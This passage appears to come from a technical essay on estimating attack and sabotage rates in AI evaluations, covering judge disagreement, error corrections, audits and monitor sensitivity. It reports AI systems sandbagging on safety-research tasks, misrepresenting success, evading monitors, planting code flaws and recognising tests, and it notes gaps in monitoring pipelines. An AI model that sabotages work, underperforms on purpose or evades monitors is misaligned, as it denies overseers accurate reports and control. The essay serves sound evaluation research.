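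In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring what they miss.

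### Disagreement about what an agent did

Reviewers can agree almost perfectly on one question about a run and hardly at all on another. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) audited programs that label agents' behaviour. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls. One program labelled an agent as having verified its work if the agent repeated a calculation.

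Two annotators read the same 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the detector's labels. They agreed in all 40 on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 30 on whether the agent had verified its work. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For verification, kappa between the researchers was 0.29, with about 65% agreement expected by chance. The detector and one of the researchers also had a kappa of 0.29, on a different selection of runs. With labels this unstable, the detector's measured sensitivity depends heavily on whose labels the evaluator uses.

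The annotators also read 60 cases in which the calculator had returned a wrong value. They agreed in 32 of 35 comparable cases on which value the agent used afterwards, but in only 24 of 42 on whether the agent had silently corrected the error. Part of the disagreement came from the definition of a silent correction, which excluded cases where the agent repeated the calculation. One annotator counted eight such cases anyway, and the other counted none of them. Against the labels of the annotator who counted them, the detector's estimated sensitivity was 50%, or 83% with those eight cases set aside.

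An evaluator can avoid some of these disagreements by asking reviewers to record what the agent did and using a program to apply the definition of a successful attack. For a prompt injection, reviewers might record the recipient and contents of each email, and the program would use a fixed rule to determine whether sending it achieved the attacker's goal.

### Willingness to comply or usable harm

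Evaluators of jailbreaks also define success in different ways. The most permissive definition counts any reply without a refusal phrase. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was willing to comply. StrongReject also rates the quality of the answer, and HarmBench's classifier requires the reply to carry out the harmful request in substance.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies to harmful requests. In 800 it refuses or talks about something else, in 120 it complies but provides nothing useful, and in 80 it provides usable harmful content. Judge A looks for compliance and flags 76 of the usable replies, 108 of the useless ones and 8 of the others. Judge B looks for usable content and flags 72 of the usable replies, 12 of the useless ones and none of the others.

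| | Compliance counts as success | Only usable harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 20% | 8% |
| Judge A, sensitivity and specificity | 0.92 and 0.99 | 0.95 and 0.87 |
| Judge B, sensitivity and specificity | 0.42 and 1.00 | 0.90 and 0.99 |

Judge B's sensitivity is 0.90 when measured against labels for usable harm and 0.42 against labels for compliance, although its verdicts are the same in both cases. Its reported attack success rate of 8.4% becomes 8% when corrected with the usable-harm labels and 20% with the compliance labels. Each corrected rate is right for its own definition of success, so an evaluator who uses a sensitivity published under one definition to estimate the rate under the other will get the wrong rate.

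A model's willingness to help with a harmful request is the better measure of whether a safeguard held, because an equally willing but more capable model might give instructions that work. Whether the response could be used to cause harm is closer to the danger the current model poses, but recognising a usable response often takes expertise.

Whether a reply is "safe" is even more open to interpretation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models score replies separately for refusal, safety, helpfulness, warnings and two other qualities. For requests that included advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges found almost no refusals. Unlike the other judges, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give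 such advice. The judges agreed more on requests about violence, where it is more obvious what a model should not do.

The strictness of the instructions can matter as much as the definition. Fox and colleagues gave one language model the same 1,295 suspected errors in medical notes under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject a suspected error if it could defend the note at all, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% under the first set to 96.5% under the second. The researchers argue that neither standard is the true one and that an error rate means little without the instructions that produced it. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell evaluation tools, but they published their prompts and model versions.

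### Testing whether the reply answered the request

In an example from Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection, and the model explains how to investigate a compromised wallet. A language model judge scored this as a successful jailbreak. Their alternative, published in October 2026, works backwards from the reply:

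1. A language model sees only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer. It leaves out anything that the reply merely repeats or refuses. If nothing remains, the attack failed.
2. A language model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, a model compares the reconstructed request and the decoy with the original, and chooses whichever asks for the same thing, or neither.
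4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

Davis and colleagues tested this on human-labelled replies, using three small judging models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for each type of reply, where 0 means full agreement with the human label and 1 means none:

| Type of reply | Human label | Reconstruction | Judge asked whether the reply complies | No refusal phrase |
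|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | Failure | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | Failure | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Incoherent reply | Failure | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete answer | Success | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Substantive answer | Success | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The reconstruction test almost never labels a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes. Davis and colleagues intended it to be conservative and warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe. The human labels count incomplete answers as successes. If success required usable harm, some of those answers would be failures, and the test would be right to reject them.

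They also work out what the test can say about the true rate. Let g be the share of replies from which the request can be reconstructed. If at most a share u of successful replies hide the request and at most a share v of failed ones reveal it, then

(g − v)/(1 − v) ≤ α ≤ g/(1 − u).

In their data, about 40% of substantive answers hid the request and about 6% of incoherent replies revealed it. If those values are upper limits on the two error rates, a g of 30% implies a true rate between about 26% and 50%, and a g of 2% implies one between zero and 3.3%.

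Davis and colleagues also scored I-GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The reported attack success rate varied with the judging model, from 6% to 88% when the judge was simply asked whether the reply complied, from 22% to 50% with StrongReject's rubric, and from 36% to 48% with the reconstruction test. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave 78%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the replies themselves, because each judging model also guided its own run of the attack.

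### Second reviewers, visible flags and expert panels

In blind double review, two people label each run without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. If each catches 80% of successes independently, at least one of them catches 96%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, that falls to about 90%. Double review takes twice as much reviewing and includes both reviewers' false alarms, but it also reveals unclear definitions, as it did for the silent corrections.

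Assisted review, in which reviewers see the judge's flags and check each one, is faster and can help them notice details they would otherwise miss. But it also makes the human labels depend on the judge, which could easily produce the pattern in the earlier example, where a sensitivity of 60% appeared to be 74%.

In the audit by Adeniji and colleagues, one of the researchers reviewed 90 runs with the detectors' labels visible and confirmed all the labels in a single step for 67 of them. This reviewer agreed with the detector on whether the agent had recovered from a wrong calculator result in all 19 comparable runs. The blind annotators agreed with it in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 runs. Visible labels may not be the only reason for the difference, since the reviewer had also chosen the runs, and the researchers had used that review to improve the detector.

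In the medical scribe census, two clinicians checked a total of 46 suspected errors and called 45 genuine, including all 13 that the automated panel had rejected. This agreement is hard to interpret, because nearly all the flags may have been right, or the clinicians may tend to accept what they are asked to check. Adding false flags to runs known to be clean would help to separate these explanations, as would having reviewers record a verdict before they see the flag.

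Expert panels help when the question needs specialist knowledge, but experts disagree too. In another preprint led by Bergman, which Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. A majority vote hides such disagreement. If 60% of experts would count an incomplete set of instructions as a successful attack, two randomly chosen panels of three would give it opposite labels about 46% of the time. The panel's time may be better spent writing a definition that reviewers can apply consistently.

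### Measuring the reviewers

The evaluator can also measure the reviewers' detection rate, r, directly by mixing runs with verified successes into the review queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 such runs, r is 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. If an audit then finds successes in 1% of runs, that would imply a true share of 1.1% to 1.5%, assuming no false alarms and ignoring the audit's sampling error. The true share could be higher if the planted successes are easier to spot than real ones.

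A latent class model can estimate the reviewer's error rates without planted runs, as in the study of bacterial cultures, but the estimates leave out any blind spot that reviewers and judges share. The model also cannot show which definition of success is right. When reviewers disagree about the definition, the evaluator can report a separate success rate for each definition.

Human labels are still usually the best reference available. Success is often defined by human judgement, such as how experts would apply a company's usage policy, and a model can only approximate that. People can also be very consistent when the question is concrete, as the 40 out of 40 agreements on final answers show. Their known errors are often smaller than the differences between judges. Reviewers who miss a fifth of successes would report a true success rate of 1.25% as 1%, whereas changing the judging model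 moved the reported success rate of I-GCG from 6% to 88%.

The case for treating human reviewers' judgments as the truth is weaker when reviewers have little time or see only the agent's own account of what it did. In those situations, giving them the original evidence is more useful than adding another reviewer. In the failed pizza order, a second person reading the same log would probably have believed it too, but anyone who opened the cart could have counted the items.

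## What transfers to jailbreak, prompt injection and sabotage evaluations

How well a method transfers depends on the setting. A reviewer can judge a jailbreak from the reply alone, and a prompt injection usually aims for a specific action that a program can check. Sabotage is harder to evaluate because it looks like an honest mistake, and even a reviewer who finds the flaw may not know whether the agent intended it. In the table, an estimate is a rate with an interval, a bound is an upper or lower limit on the rate, and a warning is evidence of a problem without a usable figure.

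| Method | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | Yes, if people label similar attacks by the same definition of success. Estimate, but a wide one at low rates | Only for free-text goals, with labels from the agent under test. Estimate | Only for sabotage like the planted cases. Warning |
| Latent class models | Partly, if success is a clear yes or no and an audit tests for shared misses. Estimate with the audit, otherwise a warning | Partly, for free-text goals, with the same audit. Estimate with the audit, otherwise a warning | No, because nobody can test whether the detectors err independently on real sabotage. Warning |
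| Composites | Yes, if the judges raise almost no false alarms. Lower bound | Yes, as "any outcome check is true". Lower bound on all harms | Only for choosing which runs to investigate. Warning |
| Random audits | Yes, if reviewers share a definition of success. Estimate, or an upper bound if they find nothing | Yes, on the runs where every check is false. Estimate, or an upper bound if reviewers find nothing | Partly, if the evaluator knows how much reviewers miss. Upper bound for flaws they can recognise |
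| Direct outcome checks | Rarely, when a program can test the answer. Estimate for those requests | Yes, if the injection reached a capable agent. Estimate for the listed goals | Only for harmful tasks that the evaluator assigns. Estimate of ability, not of willingness |
| Capture–recapture | Partly, if reviewers raise few false alarms. Rough lower bound | Yes, for actions missing from the logs, if a different kind of record exists. Estimate | Partly, for flaws but not for intent. Warning that more flaws remain |

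### Jailbreaks

Random audits suit jailbreaks best because the reviewer has the complete reply and can often judge it in about a minute. Requests in fields such as chemistry may need an expert, though.

A program can rarely score whether a jailbreak succeeded, except when the request has a testable answer, such as code that either runs or doesn't. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) built detection tasks from 44 existing benchmarks of AI misbehaviour. All four jailbreak benchmarks relied on a language model or trained classifier to score success, while all four prompt injection benchmarks used fixed rules.

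Because success is a matter of degree, a detector's threshold matters as much as its ability to rank replies. Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions with probabilities. On human-labelled replies from StrongReject, it agreed with people as well as the benchmark's own judge did, with a kappa of 0.81 for both. But its average probability did not match the share of failures on each benchmark, so a threshold that worked on one did not carry over to the next. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with ten labelled items, which may be enough for that purpose but is far too few to measure the sensitivity needed for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

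Latent class models have a similar problem, since they sort replies into two groups without a set threshold for how harmful a reply must be to count. The evaluator can check the grouping by labelling a random sample of replies. Capture–recapture usually underestimates the total number of successful jailbreaks, because reviewers find blatant successes more easily than partial ones. Disagreement between detectors is still useful for checking the labels. Guo and colleagues looked at cases where Jev confidently contradicted a benchmark, and found defects that changed the labels in three benchmarks. In four others, the label depended on information the detector didn't have.

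Evaluators can also reduce the number of replies they need when harmful ones are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often. Each output then gets the weight

w = P(output | original model) / P(output | unsafe model).

A harmful output that is 50 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as one fiftieth of an output. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. This reduces the number of samples needed but doesn't correct the judge's errors, because a harmful output that the judge misses adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

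### Prompt injections

If an attacker's goal is a definite action, the evaluator can tell whether the attack succeeded in every run by checking whether the action happened. The evaluator still has to check that the injection reached the agent and exclude undelivered attacks from the success rate. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, most injections did not reach the agent.

Judges are still needed for goals that consist of free text and for harms that the people who wrote the checks didn't foresee. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explains that OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks, has labels from both a program and a judge. The program inspects the final state of the environment and labels it safe or unsafe. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the run and labels it "not reached", "safe", "attempted" or "completed".

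Comparing two such labels shows which runs to read first. If the program finds a safe state but the judge finds a completed harm, the agent may have done damage that the program doesn't check for, or the judge may have raised a false alarm. If the program finds an unsafe state and the judge finds nothing wrong, the judge probably missed something. Reviewers also need a random sample of the runs that both the program and the judge passed, or they will repeat the main fault of discrepant analysis.

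The statistical methods are needed less here. For free-text goals, a Rogan–Gladen correction works best with labelled runs of the agent under test, because judges' error rates differ so much between agents. The share of runs in which at least one outcome check is true is a lower bound on the share with some harm. Capture–recapture can estimate how many actions are missing from the logs if a different kind of record, such as outgoing mail, shows some of them.

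### What a reviewer can establish about sabotage

An evaluator who plants a case of sabotage knows that it was deliberate, but in an ordinary run nobody can observe the agent's intent. A badly chosen training setting looks the same whether the agent chose it to sabotage the project or by mistake.

One way around this problem is to ask whether a run contains a flaw that changes its result. A random audit can estimate the share of runs with such flaws. That share includes honest errors, so it is an upper bound on sabotage, at least for the kinds of flaw reviewers can recognise.

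Comparing results on matched tasks can give some evidence of intent without a verdict on any single run. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 10% of ordinary tasks and in 12% of equally difficult tasks that it might have a reason to sabotage. The formula for subtracting a background rate gives an excess of (0.12 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 2.2%. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI, whose model GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated an intention to withhold help.

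A gap like this is a strong warning, although the framing might affect performance for other reasons. The method is also poor at detecting rare sabotage. An evaluator needs about 15,000 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11%.

Misconduct that leaves plain evidence in the record is easier to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe monitor evasion in about another 2%. These are reported rates, which may be too high or too low. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions for each type of misconduct, about half of the sessions flagged for each would be false alarms. Misconduct that the agents concealed well would be missing from the count.

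### How often auditors find planted sabotage

Shenoy and colleagues measured how well people detect research sabotage. One human researcher, standing in for a capable but disloyal AI, carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly. The researcher then repeated nine of them, three of those twice, to try to reach a false conclusion. The resulting 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws.

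Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time and access to the code, the logs, the final report and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use other AI models and run their own experiments. The researchers told them that each project had a 50% chance of having been sabotaged.

The auditors thought sabotage more likely than not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. This gives a sensitivity of 0.55, a specificity of 0.65 and a J of only 0.20. They did worse at finding the planted flaw, identifying it fully in 27 of 155 chances (17%) and partly in 14 (9%).

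The best AI auditors probably did better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws on average, even though it couldn't run experiments. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, Fable 5.1 was more suspicious of the sabotaged project 73% of the time, compared with 59% for people and 50% for guessing. With only ten experiments, these differences could be due to chance.

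The auditors also tended to miss the same flaws. Of the 33 flaws, 16 were not identified by anyone, even in part. Each audit missed about 74% of the flaws it could have found, and between three and six people could have found each flaw. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, only about 8 would have been missed by everyone. Even with the AI audits included, 13 flaws were never fully identified. A latent class model that assumed these auditors erred independently would have left out many of the flaws, much as in the shared-blind-spot example.

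Auditors have had more success when the question is whether a whole model is misaligned. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward signal. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, without training them to conceal this. An automated auditing agent found one of them by itself, and a person found the other two by reading the transcripts the agent had scored as most concerning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes another test, in which an automated audit caught 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly.

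Auditing a whole model is easier in one respect than reviewing a single run, because an auditor can question the model many times and one revealing answer may be enough. But these audits can also fail. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports that the most recent of four such exercises used a model trained to put flaws into code only under certain conditions. The alignment audit did not create those conditions and missed the model, although the company's monitor of internal use caught its harmful behaviour.

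That monitor's sensitivity varied greatly between test sets. In SHADE-Arena, one of the benchmarks, the evaluator gives an agent a harmful side task to complete alongside its ordinary one.

| Cases | Share that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, attempted with extended reasoning | 97% |
| Successful side tasks in a second, unpublished benchmark | 93% of 69 |
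| Transcripts that people made in an internal red-teaming exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| The best strategy found by an outside red-teamer | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal use | 1% |

### Why planted cases cannot give one sensitivity

Planted cases measure how well a monitor detects sabotage of the same kind. As with any judge, the monitor's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of cases, and we don't know the mix for real sabotage. If nine in ten real cases resembled the SHADE-Arena tasks and the rest resembled the red-teamer's best strategy, the monitor would catch about 87% of them. If those proportions were reversed, it would catch about 10%. More planted cases would make the 97% estimate for SHADE-Arena more precise, but would not show how common each kind of real sabotage is.

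An agent that chose when to attack could favour attacks that are harder to detect. Shenoy and colleagues asked their saboteur to rate how easy each attack would be to detect before seeing the audits. For the two attacks it rated hardest to detect, no person or AI model identified any of the planted flaws, even in part. The auditors were no less suspicious of these projects, but they couldn't explain what was wrong. Two attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that an average over all planted attacks may overstate what auditors would find if the agent chose when to attack.

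Real sabotage may be easier to catch than these results suggest, partly because the saboteur in the study had already completed an honest version of each experiment and so knew which conclusion to avoid. Researchers who tried to predict the results of six of the experiments in advance were fully right on only about 40% of the questions, so a real saboteur with less information might make more mistakes. Shenoy and colleagues also note that one person devised every attack and that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do better.

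Even if the measured error rates applied to real projects, they would be too high for us to correct a reported rate reliably. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, the auditors would flag about 35% of all projects, and only 1.6% of those flags would be correct, as Shenoy and colleagues calculate. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which is 0.20 here, so it multiplies every error by five. With only 49 audits of honest projects, the uncertainty in the specificity alone would give the corrected rate a 95% margin of about ±67 percentage points, even if we treat all the audits as independent.

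### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The evaluation then has the wrong true rate, and better detection can't fix that. If an agent recognises a share e of the tests and never sabotages those,

α(test) = (1 − e)·α(use).

An agent that would sabotage 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and avoids sabotage in those, would sabotage only 0.2% of tests. If the agent recognised none of the tests, 1,000 tests without sabotage would put its real rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If it recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 would be evidence about real use, and the bound would rise to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests would not bound the real rate at all.

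Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Mythos Preview by suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. This modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic acknowledges it has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose misalignment that appears only in realistic situations.

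For this reason, the company relies mainly on data from real internal use, where there is no test to recognise. Evaluators can then measure the behaviour they care about, but because nobody planted the sabotage, they don't know the true outcomes and have to rely on a monitor whose sensitivity to real sabotage is unknown.

Evaluations can also miss behaviour because they don't include the situations in which it occurs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring. The failures don't imply that the model had recognised the earlier tests.

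### What developers report about unflagged runs

Developers have published a good deal about how their monitors work, but much less about what they miss. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said a language model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agents made for more than 90% of employees. This produced about 10,000 flags a week, and a second model removed common false alarms. The company had not tested its monitors from end to end. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems.

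A monitor that checks 10% of actions gives weak protection against a single harmful act, but it can be enough to estimate a rate if the 10% is a random sample. Anthropic's monitor also reads the earlier steps of a run, so it probably covers more of the long runs than the short ones. An estimate would have to weight the runs to correct for this.

By April, the monitoring covered most internal use of agents. The second stage discarded 95% of the first stage's flags, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. When Anthropic planted five red-team transcripts in a day of traffic, the second stage forwarded four. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the full process did not bring them to researchers' attention.

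Losses compound across the stages. Suppose a monitor covers 60% of runs and flags 90% of the sabotage in them, and a second stage passes on 80% of those flags. Only 43% of sabotage would then reach a person. If that person recognised 55% of it, the whole process would have a sensitivity of 24%. This calculation assumes that the stages err independently, so testing the complete process would be better.

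In both reports, Anthropic says that researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in areas such as training and automated behavioural tests, and "did not observe many important false negatives". They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, or by other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores. This is the right kind of check for misses, but a reader can't calculate a bound from it without knowing how many transcripts were random and how many misses they contained. The February report adds that people read only a small handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts.

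Human approval of individual actions may also catch less than it appears to. In the same report, Anthropic says that employees' review of commands seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suggests that people have become less cautious because almost nothing they review is malicious. Reviewers in a large audit for rare sabotage could easily become less cautious for the same reason.

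METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence depended partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This record is good evidence against frequent and obvious sabotage but weak evidence against subtle flaws, particularly because customers' use was not monitored for sabotage.

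The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. This was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. The 1,197 may include false alarms, and they leave out anything that Sonnet 5 missed.

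### The cost of a clean audit

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs are missed attacks, a perfect reviewer must audit 2,995 of them and find no missed attacks. A reviewer who recognises only a share r of missed attacks must audit about 3,000/r runs with the same result. The table assumes that a review takes one minute for a jailbreak reply and 90 minutes for a research project, which is the time Shenoy and colleagues allowed.

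| Type of run | Share of misses the reviewer recognises | Clean audits needed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak reply | 100% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Research project | 100% | 2,995 | 4,500 hours |
| Research project | 55% | 5,445 | 8,200 hours |
| Research project | 17% | 17,620 | 26,400 hours |

The jailbreak audit would take one person a week or two. The quickest sabotage audit would take one person about two and a half years, and it assumes a reviewer far better than any Shenoy and colleagues observed. The 55% in the third row is the share of sabotaged projects that their auditors flagged, and the 17% is how often the auditors fully identified a planted flaw.

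These audits are also likely to produce false alarms. Auditors who flag 35% of honest projects would flag about 1,000 of 3,000 projects even if none were sabotaged. Each flagged project would need a longer investigation, which might show that it has a flaw but not that the agent intended it.

Reviewers can read fewer runs if they sample more heavily from those a model scores as suspicious and correct for the uneven sampling with inverse probability weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies this idea to content moderation, where violations are rare. The benefit is smaller for sabotage that the model gives low suspicion scores, because those runs seldom enter the sample.

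AI auditors could make large audits affordable, and on the evidence so far they may already find more sabotage than human auditors do. Evaluators would still have to use planted cases to estimate the AI auditors' detection rate, and the bound would apply only to the kinds of sabotage that were planted.

### A worked reporting template

Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer agent against two prompt injections, running each combination 2,000 times. One injection is meant to make the agent send a payment to the attacker's account, which a program can verify. The other is meant to make it put a false claim into a summary, and a language model judges whether the attack succeeded. The injection reaches the agent in every run, and both agents are able to do what the attacker wants.

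| Entry in the report | Older agent, payment | Older agent, summary | Newer agent, payment | Newer agent, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attack success rate | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Runs with too little evidence to decide | 0 | 40 (2%) | 0 | 200 (10%) |
| Flagged runs that reviewers confirmed | 60 of 60 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 |
| Successes in a random sample of unflagged runs | 0 of 300 | 8 of 400 | 0 of 300 | 12 of 400 |
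| Detector's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Detector's specificity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Corrected rate | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 95% interval, if undecided runs all failed | Exact | 4.8–7.6% | Exact | 2.9–6.1% |
| Upper limit, if undecided runs all succeeded | 3.0% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 16.1% |

For the newer agent's summaries, the judge flagged 40 of 2,000 runs, and another 200 had incomplete logs, which leaves 1,760 unflagged runs with enough evidence. Reviewers sampled 400 of these and found 12 successes, or 3%, which gives an estimated 53 misses among the 1,760. Adding the 30 confirmed successes brings the total to 83, or 4.1% of all runs. The interval for the misses is 27 to 91, which gives the range of 2.9% to 6.1%. If all 200 runs with incomplete logs were also successes, the rate could be as high as 16.1%.

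The developer can say that the newer agent made fewer unauthorised payments in the test, but not that it resists false summaries better. The newer agent looks two and a half times as safe against false summaries on the judge's figures alone, but the audit found that the judge missed more of the successful attacks on that agent, and the two agents' intervals overlap.

The intervals apply only to the runs in the test, so a claim about future attacks would also have to account for sampling error. The payment rates are exact only for the payment goal. In the payment runs, reviewers looked for any other harm from the injection and found none in 300 runs for each agent, which limits such harm to about 1% of the unflagged runs. The report should also state the definition of success, how many reviewers read each run, whether they could see the judge's verdict, and how many planted successes they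 recognised.

For a sabotage evaluation, the entry should also list the kinds of sabotage the evaluator planted, the reviewers' false alarm rate on honest work, and any evidence that the agent recognised the tests. The result will usually be a bound. If reviewers recognise 55% of planted sabotage and find none in 100 randomly chosen unflagged projects, the entry could read: "At most 5.4% of unflagged projects contain sabotage of the planted kinds. We cannot bound the rate for other kinds."
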